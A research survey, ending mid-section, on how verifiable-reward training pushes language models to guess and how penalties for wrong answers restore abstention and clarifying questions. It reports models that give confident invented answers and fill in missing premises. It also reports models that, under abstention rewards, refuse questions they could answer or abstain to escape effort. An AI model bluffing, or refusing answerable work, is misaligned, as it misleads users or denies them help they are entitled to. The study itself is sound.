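# Training language models to gather information, abstain and collaborate

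## Why training on checkable answers discourages asking and abstaining

A large language model is a program that produces text in small units called tokens, choosing each one based on the text before it. Developers first pretrain the model to predict text from a very large corpus, then adjust it in post-training to follow instructions, converse and solve problems. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. When a program or an answer key decides whether a response is correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or verifiable-reward training. It suits maths, code and factual questions, and has made models much better at all three.

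Many requests do not have a checkable answer, or do not have one yet. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user whose living room is 6 metres long and who wants to know how many 60-centimetre tiles it needs. Without the width, any number is a guess. This request is under-specified, meaning that it lacks information needed to settle what a good response is, so the sensible reply is a question. Other questions have answers that neither the model nor the user knows, and the sensible reply is to admit it. Still others depend on a preference, such as which of two sound designs to build, and the decision belongs to the user. Below, "deference" covers all three behaviours: asking before assuming, admitting ignorance, and leaving to users the choices that are theirs. "Abstention" is narrower and means declining to give a definite answer, for example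 by replying "I don't know". Verifiable-reward training in its plain form rewards none of these behaviours, because of how it turns a checked answer into an update.

### From an answer check to an update

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives a detailed account of the procedure. It describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained base model by reinforcement learning alone. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses, called rollouts, to each of 32 questions. The model in training is called the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs. For maths problems, a program read the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box, and compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to responses that put their reasoning and their answer between the right tags.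 No reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a learned scoring model because it had found learned scorers prone to reward hacking in long training runs, where a policy raises the measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure. A reward based on an answer key is much harder to exploit, but it depends only on the answer.

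The step from rewards to an update uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at that time with scores from a learned reward model. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If a group of G rollouts earns the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

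$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. The update makes these tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To limit how far the policy moves, training caps the gain from any single change and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a binary reward of 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for anything else. If 4 of 16 rollouts for a question are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Normalizing by these gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87. A lucky guess on a hard question is therefore reinforced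 more strongly than a correct answer to an easier one.

If one of the failed rollouts is "I don't know" or a clarifying question, the program finds no matching answer and awards 0. The rollout then gets the same negative advantage as a confident wrong number. The format reward does not change this when all sixteen responses use the right tags, because it adds the same amount to each and subtracting the mean cancels it.

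The one exception is when all sixteen rollouts fail, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) sets out.) So on questions the model never gets right, the reward neither discourages nor encourages abstaining. The pressure to answer comes from questions the model sometimes gets right, but a habit of answering learnt on those may well carry over to questions it never gets right.

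### The arithmetic of guessing

The same conclusion follows from the reward alone. Let p be the model's chance of being right if it answers. Under a binary reward, the expected score of answering is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and the expected score of "I don't know" is 0, so answering scores higher on average whenever p is above 0. Under this reward, someone who knows nothing about a stranger's birthday should still name a date, since it will be correct one time in 365.

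The penalty is even clearer for clarifying questions. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings and the model can answer either one perfectly. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Asking which reading the user meant would guarantee a correct answer on the next turn, but a checker that treats the first reply as the final answer scores the question 0, and the conversation ends.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalize the argument about grading. They call a grader binary if it gives only scores of 0 and 1 and gives every abstention a 0. They show that abstaining is never among the best responses under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are right. Every binary grader gives a 1 to some response other than an abstention, so at least one definite answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores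 zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine use binary grading. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a ten-point scale, but even there an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Tuning a model to score well on such benchmarks will tend to produce one that bluffs. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

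Their proposed fix is to state a confidence threshold t in each question, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, and give 0 for "I don't know". At t = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so a model with probability p of being correct has a positive expected score from answering only if p − 9(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.9. The preference for guessing therefore comes from the scoring rule, and a different rule removes it, at least in theory.

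The argument identifies the best behaviour under a given grader, but a real training run may not reach it. Reinforcement learning is also not the only source of false answers, since Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining alone produces them. In their example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their framework also leaves out hidden context. If a user asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles, the error can't be detected from the prompt and response alone. They note that binary grading gives no credit for requesting clarification, but their formal result covers admitting ignorance much better than it covers asking.

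### Evidence from reasoning models

Verifiable-reward training is used mainly to produce reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and incomplete maths problems test these models directly. Huang and colleagues built 1,311 such problems from MATH 500 and the easier part of Omni-MATH. DeepSeek-R1 split each original problem into its goal, premises and background, deleted either the goal or one premise, and rewrote the rest as a natural-sounding problem. People then checked a sample. The researchers tested five models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Plus, Claude 3.7, o3-mini and Grok 3 mini.

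When given only the problem, the models asked for the missing premise in roughly a quarter of cases (range 19% to 34%). The range for missing goals was wider, from 3% to 35%. Telling the models to ask if necessary raised the overall rate to about half. Most of the questions they asked were on target, so the models seem able to ask good questions but disinclined to do so.

The models' written reasoning, which Huang and colleagues could inspect for two of the five, supports that interpretation. When a premise was missing and the model answered anyway, its reasoning mentioned the need for clarification in 19% to 28% of cases. In these failures, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about twice as long as on complete problems for MATH 500 and 1.3 to 1.4 times as long for Omni-MATH, and in roughly three quarters of them the reasoning included an attempt to fill the gap, for instance with an assumption.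 When the goal was missing, the reasoning included an invented goal in about 95% or more of failures. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models carry internal signs that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain.

The maths study cannot show that verifiable-reward training caused the failures, because it did not test the same models before that training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this. Its benchmark combines 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with no known answer and questions that involve false premises, outdated facts, matters of opinion or missing information. An LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, decides whether each response abstains, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. The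 main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

Two of the 20 models tested were reasoning models built from known instruction-tuned models: a version of Llama 3.3 70B tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, and s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B. Compared with the models they were built from, their abstention was 24% lower on average. It was lower even on maths and science questions, where s1.1 had become more accurate. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy further, but abstention stayed flat on one maths dataset and worsened on another.

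Both reasoning models in that comparison learned by imitating worked solutions from stronger models, without a reward of their own, so it is not a direct test of reinforcement learning, though it is often read as one. A smaller experiment in the same work gives more direct evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues measured what each stage of post-training changed in Tülu 3, an open model series with a checkpoint released after every stage. Recall generally improved through imitation and preference training, then dropped after the verifiable-reward stage. A larger version of the model gave consistent results. For questions with missing context, however, the sharp fall came earlier, during imitation training, possibly because the training data held few examples of that kind. So verifiable rewards made abstention worse in this series, but other stages also contributed. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) likewise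 saw refusals fall after reinforcement finetuning. According to the summary in *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), experiments with TruthRL, a method that rewards abstention, found that binary rewards encourage guessing.

Pan and colleagues also ran three newer commercial models on one dataset from each of AbstentionBench's six categories. The figures are recall percentages.

| Dataset and reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
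|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns: no known answer | 100 | 95.7 | 82.6 |
| BBQ: unclear intent | 100 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| KUQ: controversial question | 85.7 | 92.9 | 100 |
| UMWP: maths with missing context | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| QAQA: false premise | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| FreshQA: outdated facts | 73.2 | 35.7 | 19.6 |

These models abstain reliably on questions whose answers nobody knows, but so did most of the 2025 models. On maths problems with missing information, they still answer about a third of the questions they should not, even though none of the three abstained on a solvable problem in that dataset. Their abstention rates of 62% to 68% are not evidence of progress over the 25% that Huang and colleagues found, because AbstentionBench counts any expression of doubt or caveat, while the earlier figure counts only questions put to the user. The low FreshQA scores may be misleading,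 because the benchmark labels a question unanswerable if its answer changed after the older models' training data ended, and a newer model's training data may include the new answer. The samples also look small, since the scores on the controversial questions (85.7%, 92.9% and 100%) match 12, 13 and 14 out of 14. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, and without a comparison before and after reasoning training, these scores cannot show whether the penalty found in 2025 has shrunk.

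### Measuring deference and its price

Most studies measure only one part of deference. Huang and colleagues count clarifying questions. AbstentionBench does not distinguish asking from admitting ignorance, because its judge returns a single yes or no and counts a clarifying question as an abstention. A model that answered every vague request with "I can't say" would score well on it but be of little use. Neither study tests whether a model hands a decision back to the user, although AbstentionBench's questions of opinion come close. A gain on one of these measures is weak evidence of a gain on the others.

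It is just as easy to misjudge how much learning to ask reduces a model's ability to solve problems. Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-8B to imitate about 10,800 of DeepSeek-R1's responses, a mixture of correct solutions and clarifying questions. When they used only the final replies, the model asked about a missing premise in 78% of the MATH 500 cases and solved 73.4% of the complete problems. When they included the reasoning in the training data, it asked in 57% and solved 80.8%. The official Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, built from the same base, asked in 52% and solved 97.5%. The 24-point gap in solved problems between the first model and the official one can't be attributed to learning to ask alone, because the official model had gone through its developer's own post-training and the gap reflects every difference between the two.

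Measuring how much accuracy a method for correcting the bias towards guessing loses requires an answer-only baseline, which is the same starting model trained only with rewards for correct answers. Comparison with the starting model can hide a loss entirely. Suppose answer-only training would lift accuracy from 50% to 65%, and a method that also rewards abstention lifts it to 52%. Its developers can truthfully report that accuracy was preserved, even though it is 13 percentage points lower than answer-only training would have achieved. An evaluation of each method therefore needs to establish whether it restores deference and, if so, which part, and how many fewer correct answers the model gives than the answer-only baseline.

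## Rewarding "I don't know"

The most direct way to correct the bias towards guessing is to give abstention its own score. A ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where the trainer chooses the penalty λ. With λ = 0, this reduces to the ordinary binary reward.

If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-\lambda) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda$$

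while abstaining always earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 this threshold is one half. At λ = 100 it is 100/101, or about 99%, and a model that is 95% likely to be right still loses about 4 points on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same rule for benchmarks: their deduction of t/(1 − t) points is λ, and the threshold comes out as t. The idea is much older than language models, and Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace it to Chow's work of 1970 on when a classifier should decline to classify.

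Stating the penalty in the prompt did little to make models abstain when Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested it in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to maximize their expected score under penalties from 1 to 100. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. The penalty had more effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100. That increase is still small, since at that penalty the model should answer only when it is 99% sure. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that the penalty has to be applied during training.

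### From the threshold to GRPO

GRPO has no access to p. It has only the rollouts in a group and their rewards. Suppose that T of the G rollouts are correct, F are wrong and the rest abstain. The group's mean reward is (T − λF)/G, and an abstention earns 0, so with σ as the standard deviation of the rewards its advantage is

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{\lambda F - T}{G\,\sigma}$$

This is positive exactly when λF > T, or equivalently when the share of correct answers among the attempts, T/(T + F), is below λ/(1 + λ). Each group thus gives a small-sample estimate of whether p is below the threshold.

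If a group contains one abstention and three wrong answers, a binary reward gives all four rollouts the same score, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The ternary reward with λ = 1 gives the abstention 0 and each wrong answer −1, for a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The abstention then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58.

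Raising λ to 100 would not change these numbers, because the mean and standard deviation would both grow a hundredfold and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the increase. In standard GRPO, the size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain a correct answer. This could matter in practice, since *KARL* (2026) reports that, among the groups that influence abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate.

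Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with λ = 1 in *TruthRL*. They write that training encourages abstaining in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and penalizes it in groups that contain an abstention and at least one correct answer. The first claim is right, but the second is too broad. At λ = 1, abstention gets a negative advantage only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group of eight with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is about +0.90, compared with −0.38 under a binary reward. In their training run, abstentions did become rarer over time in groups with a correct answer. This is consistent with the rule, because a correct answer always has a higher advantage than an abstention in the same group, and some of these groups do push abstention down.

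Averaged over many groups, the reward minus the group mean changes sign at the same threshold, λ/(1 + λ). Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups whose rewards lie close together, which Bottman and Oblomkov note shifts the threshold. They left out the division and tested the prediction in seven settings, one of which rewarded a small model for abstaining on school maths problems. When the model's success rate before training was above the threshold for attempting a checkable answer, no run ended with the model largely giving up on such answers. Below the threshold, the outcome was less predictable. In some settings the success rate rose fast enough during training to make attempts worthwhile.

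### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues used the ternary reward to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested both models on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require combining several facts. The models answered from memory in one setting and with retrieved documents in the other. These documents were up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG and Wikipedia passages for the other benchmarks. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the answers against reference answers.

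The answer-only baseline in the comparison is a run with a binary reward. The figures are percentages of questions, averaged over the four benchmarks, and the models abstained on the rest.

| Model and setting | Correct: prompted | Correct: binary reward | Correct: TruthRL | Wrong: prompted | Wrong: binary reward | Wrong: TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 | 52.2 | 44.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 18.8 |
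| Llama, from memory | 32.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 20.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 | 47.9 | 37.6 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 | 28.6 | 18.6 | 61.4 | 70.6 | 12.9 |

Binary rewards nearly eliminated abstention. For Llama with documents, abstention fell from 8% of questions to 0.1%, whereas TruthRL raised it to 37%. TruthRL also reduced wrong answers in every case, by 29 to 58 percentage points compared with the binary reward.

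TruthRL gave fewer correct answers than the answer-only baseline in all four settings, by 5.7 to 10.3 points (7.8 for Llama with documents). Wei and colleagues say that it improves accuracy, particularly with retrieval, but this is true only for Llama with documents when compared with the prompted model (44.4% against 37.7%). In the other three settings, TruthRL gave fewer correct answers than the prompted model.

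Their baselines also include R-Tuning, an earlier supervised method that teaches abstention by imitation. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model first answers each training question 256 times. If it is never right, "I don't know" replaces the reference answer, and the model then trains on the edited data. The labels reflect what the model knew when it was sampled, so they can go out of date as it learns. R-Tuning's results were erratic. Answering from memory, Qwen got only 11.3% of questions wrong, slightly fewer than with TruthRL, but it also got only 9.8% right. Llama, given documents, still answered 48.8% of questions wrongly. On GSM8K, school maths problems unlike the training data, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of questions and solved 2.4%, while TruthRL solved 84.6%, slightly more than the prompted model. Wei and colleagues also added the 256-sample labels to the ternary reward,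 giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model had never got right, but this did not improve TruthRL either.

Wei and colleagues rank the methods by a truthfulness score, by default the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For Llama with documents, TruthRL scores 25.6, the binary reward 4.5 and prompting −16.4. The score is the average ternary reward at λ = 1, which gives TruthRL an advantage because it was trained on that measure. The score also penalizes a wrong answer exactly as much as it rewards a correct one and places abstention halfway between, so a model that always said "I don't know" would score 0. When the models answer from memory, 0 is higher than the average score of every method except TruthRL. On MuSiQue, 0 is higher than TruthRL's score too, in all four settings.

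TruthRL stayed ahead of prompting and the supervised baselines as the value of an abstention varied from −0.5 to +0.5. The paper kept the penalty for a mistake fixed, but its averages allow a rough check of other penalties. For Llama with documents, TruthRL gives 7.8 fewer correct answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the binary reward, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for a mistake is more than about 0.27 times the value of a correct answer. In the other settings, the break-even point lies between 0.13 and 0.29. Mistakes surely do more harm than that in most uses of a factual assistant.

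Withholding answers at random would also reduce mistakes, so it matters whether the model abstains on the right questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* by comparing methods at equal coverage, the share of questions answered. They reran TruthRL's training on three models and tested the results on three factual benchmarks. About 84% of the questions the trained models abstained on were ones the starting models had got wrong, so the abstentions were far from random. But a confidence estimate that compared the meanings of several sampled answers was equally good at picking which of the starting models' answers to withhold.

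Zhang and colleagues then trained the same starting models with a reward only for correct answers, and added a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to withhold low-confidence answers. When this combination answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The difference is small, but it suggests that much of TruthRL's benefit is available without any reward for abstaining.

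The checker's accuracy also matters. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a rule-based checker, the resulting model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and answered none correctly. A likely reason is that fixed rules reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If a checker rejects three in ten correct answers, a model that is right 60% of the time appears to be right 42% of the time, which is below the threshold at λ = 1.

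### Changing the size of the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and train a separate model for each value of λ. In their maths experiment, every run started from the same version of Qwen3.5-4B, after a short warm-up on answer format, so the λ = 0 run is a fair answer-only baseline. The results below are percentages, averaged over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 competition problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset.

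| λ | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 67 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 91 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 95.8 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the mistakes at a cost of less than one point of accuracy. Going from 5 to 10, by contrast, cost 19 points of accuracy to avoid another 2.5 points of mistakes. (The researchers chose the checkpoint for each run by its reward on these same problems, so the figures may be slightly flattering.)

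The λ = 0 model was right 34% of the time on problems where the λ = 1 model abstained in at least half of its attempts, compared with 88% overall. The λ = 10 model abstained on many more problems, and the λ = 0 model was right on 75% of those. Abstaining on them maximizes the reward because 75% is below the threshold of 91%, though it would be odd to say that a model doesn't know the answers to such problems.

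The penalty reduced accuracy much more on medical questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced correct answers from 50% to 32% and wrong answers from 50% to 22%. At λ = 5 the model left 93% of questions unanswered, and at λ = 10 it abstained on nearly all of them. In maths, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by less than one point, probably because the maths model was either very likely or very unlikely to solve most problems, while the medical model was often choosing between two or three plausible options.

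A third experiment used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 1, Qwen3-1.7B solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, against about 85% solved with λ = 0, while a penalty of 20 made it abstain on everything. (*KARL* reports such a collapse even with λ = 1, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theoretical account of it.)

The puzzles also show that a model can earn the reward for abstaining before it reaches the limit of its knowledge. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions and found that 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "this is taking too long", while only 23% cited the puzzle's difficulty. Responses longer than 4,096 tokens counted as formatting errors, which were penalized one and a half times as heavily as wrong answers. A model can avoid that penalty by stopping early with "I don't know". On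 one puzzle that the λ = 0 model always solved, the λ = 10 model abstained in 72% of attempts. In one of these, it followed the same reasoning as the λ = 0 model but stopped just short of the solution.

The reward restores only one part of deference. Reinforced Hesitation assumes that every question has a checkable answer, and it gives a score of 0 to the words "I don't know". A clarifying question is neither a correct answer nor those words, so it would probably count as wrong or badly formatted and lose points. A model that should ask which of two phones the user owns would therefore score better by saying "I don't know".

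Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2. Mohamadi and colleagues show that this is the same decision problem as a penalty of λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* reports the following results on MedMCQA, in percentages of questions.

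| r | Equivalent λ | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.60 | 37.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

The pattern fits the theory well. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 25% there is nothing to gain from abstaining, and neither model abstained. Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly before training, and it stopped answering most of them once the threshold reached 50%. Qwen started at 67.5% and began abstaining more gradually. The individual figures are imprecise, with a margin of roughly ten points each, because the test set had only about 100 questions. There is also no true answer-only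 run. The closest is r = −0.5, where Qwen's accuracy was lower than before training.

On open-ended maths, the abstention reward had no effect at first. Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems before training, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces. After training at r = −0.25, it solved 66% of the problems and never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore added an earlier supervised stage to teach abstention, in which they replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, this model solved 35%, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They report that this halved the wrong answers while lowering accuracy by only 10 points, which is roughly right compared with the untrained model. But the run that never abstained is in effect an answer-only baseline, and compared with that run, accuracy fell by 31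 points and wrong answers by only 8. With a supervised stage modelled on R-Tuning instead, the model solved only 21%.

### Who should set the penalty

The penalty λ is how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, divided by how much better a correct answer is than no answer. If a correct answer saves someone ten minutes of searching and a wrong one wastes ten, λ is 1. If acting on the wrong answer takes a thousand minutes to put right, λ is 100. A student revising for an exam and a nurse about to give an injection may ask an identical question about a dose, and neither the question nor the answer key shows who is asking. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a λ of about 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, and advise choosing it based on the rates of wrong answers and abstentions on development data. Those who deploy the model or rely on it are the ones who can judge the consequences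 of its answers and abstentions, but under a ternary reward the developer has to fix λ before training starts.

Pan and colleagues object to a single value for another reason. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5 for every question, however hard, so they replace the fixed reward of 0 for abstaining with one that runs from +1 when all attempts in the group fail to −1 when all succeed. But p already reflects a question's difficulty. Their abstention reward is positive when the success rate is below one half, where attempting has a negative value, and negative when it is above. This strengthens the existing incentives to abstain below one half and attempt above it, but leaves the threshold at 0.5. It also doesn't distinguish the student from the nurse, because the stakes of a question do not depend on how often the model gets it right.

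One way to let the user choose the penalty is to train a single model on many penalties and state the chosen one in each prompt. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH, raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased the abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better.

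Keeping several models and asking the most cautious one first worked better. If the λ = 10 model abstains, the question passes to the λ = 5 model, and so on down to λ = 0. On MATH, the full chain solved 90.0% of problems and got 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. If the operator stopped before the λ = 0 model, 88.5% would be solved, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% unanswered. The operator can choose where to stop, but has to train and run up to five models.

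Retraining with a different penalty may not reliably control how often a model abstains. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they varied the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues did see a change on CRAG, where Llama abstained on 15% of questions at a reward of −0.5, 24% at 0 and 34% at 0.5. (They judged 0 the best setting, but they used the truthfulness score, which is what a reward of 0 optimizes.) The cancellation in standard GRPO may partly explain the small effect that Zhang and colleagues found, because in a group of only abstentions and wrong answers, any abstention reward above −1 produces the same update.

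Zhang and colleagues instead favour training for correct answers and leaving abstention to a confidence threshold outside the model, which an operator can set separately for each use and change at any time. How well this works depends on the confidence estimate. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained to state its confidence in words, whose answers were withheld when that confidence fell below λ/(1 + λ). The two approaches performed nearly equally at a penalty of λ = 1. At λ = 10, using stated confidence left 55% of problems unanswered, compared with 34% for the model trained at that penalty, with almost the same share of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its stated confidence. This may explain its better results, although they tested it on factual questions and not on maths.

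## Why abstention rewards can cost correct answers, and how they are repaired

A ternary reward loses some correct answers by design, because it favours abstaining whenever the model's chance of being right is below the threshold. Training can also go wrong and produce a model that abstains when its chance of being right is well above the threshold. These extra abstentions have no benefit, because they lower the model's score even under its own training reward.

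### The abstention trap

*KARL* calls this failure the abstention trap. It trains Llama 3.1 8B on the factual questions in NaturalQuestions, with eight rollouts per question and the ternary reward at λ = 1.

Early in training, the model produces no correct rollouts for many questions, and most of the groups that influence abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstention always has a positive advantage in these groups, as the previous section showed.

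The update therefore makes "I don't know" more likely, even on questions the model could answer, because the same weights produce every response. Correct answers become rarer, so fewer groups contain one that could earn a higher reward than the abstentions. Eventually groups consist entirely of abstentions, and all their rewards and advantages are 0. Learning then stops, because the model no longer produces correct answers that could be rewarded. At a batch size of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. Accuracy also dropped early at batch sizes of 128 and 256, though less severely.

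*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* tests whether training on hard questions can make a model stop answering easy ones. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of questions it could answer and questions it mostly could not, with enough hard questions that answering everything lost points on average. On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. Both results held in all three repetitions.

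The usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model does little to prevent it from abstaining on everything. If the model answers with probability a, the gradients of the reward and the penalty both contain the factor a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.001 at a = 0.001. The penalty therefore has little corrective effect once the model rarely answers. Discarding uniform groups and sampling new ones doesn't help either, because it leaves the average update per rollout unchanged. The problem can also be hard to see in the training curve, because a model that starts with a negative average reward improves to 0 by always abstaining.

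*KARL* calls the trap irreversible, which may be too strong. In a single run, the other researchers saw a 7B model collapse within ten steps, abstain almost every time for about 6,000 steps, and then recover. Such a late recovery is of little practical help, since *KARL*'s own runs lasted at most 300 steps. The 1.5B and 7B experiments made abstention unusually easy to learn by restricting the first token to a choice between answering and refusing.

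Whether a run collapses depends on the penalty and on how good the model is at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model that was right on 70% of school maths problems when it answered, so the expected reward for answering was zero at a penalty of about 2.3. In a run with a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering, probably because its success rate rose soon enough to make the expected reward positive. Both runs with a penalty of about 9 ended with the model answering at most 3% of held-out problems. For Llama on NaturalQuestions, the expected reward for answering is negative at the start even with a penalty of 1, because 38.7% of its answers are right and 55.3% are wrong.

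### Building accuracy before abstention

*KARL* makes two changes. The first is a reward that depends on the group:

| Group | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one rollout is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No rollout is correct | none | +1 | −1 |

Each kind of group now has only two reward levels, so after GRPO's normalization the advantages don't depend on the size of the rewards. Groups in the first row get the same advantages as under a binary reward, and those in the second row get the same advantages as under the ternary reward. The new rule therefore penalizes abstention on questions the model has shown it can answer correctly, but it doesn't change the advantages in the groups that cause the trap. Used alone, it gave 36.0% correct answers and 50.0% abstentions on NaturalQuestions, close to the ternary reward's 34.9% and 53.6%.

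The second change deals with those groups. For the first half of training, half of the questions use a plain binary reward, which produces no update from a group of only wrong answers and abstentions. The other half keep the group-dependent reward, so the model still abstains sometimes. For the second half of training, every question uses the group-dependent reward, which turns persistent mistakes into abstentions.

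When the researchers replaced the first stage's mixture with the binary reward for all questions, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage could reinforce only what the model still produced. It answered 55.5% of questions correctly and 44.5% wrong. The method also needs hard training questions. When trained on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test set and got 51.0% wrong.

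Bottman and Oblomkov arrived at a similar schedule on a logic task in which a model could either make an unchecked claim for a guaranteed reward or attempt a checkable answer. They first rewarded only verified answers, then switched to a reward that made attempts less attractive. By the end of training, the model gave the honest verdict in 78% to 82% of the relevant cases, compared with 20% to 47% when it trained with the second reward from the start. They did not test the schedule on "I don't know" responses, but the same explanation applies, because a model that has already become more accurate earns more reward on average by answering.

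### One lucky rollout

Under the group-dependent reward, a single correct rollout makes abstaining score as badly as a wrong answer, even if every other attempt in the group fails.

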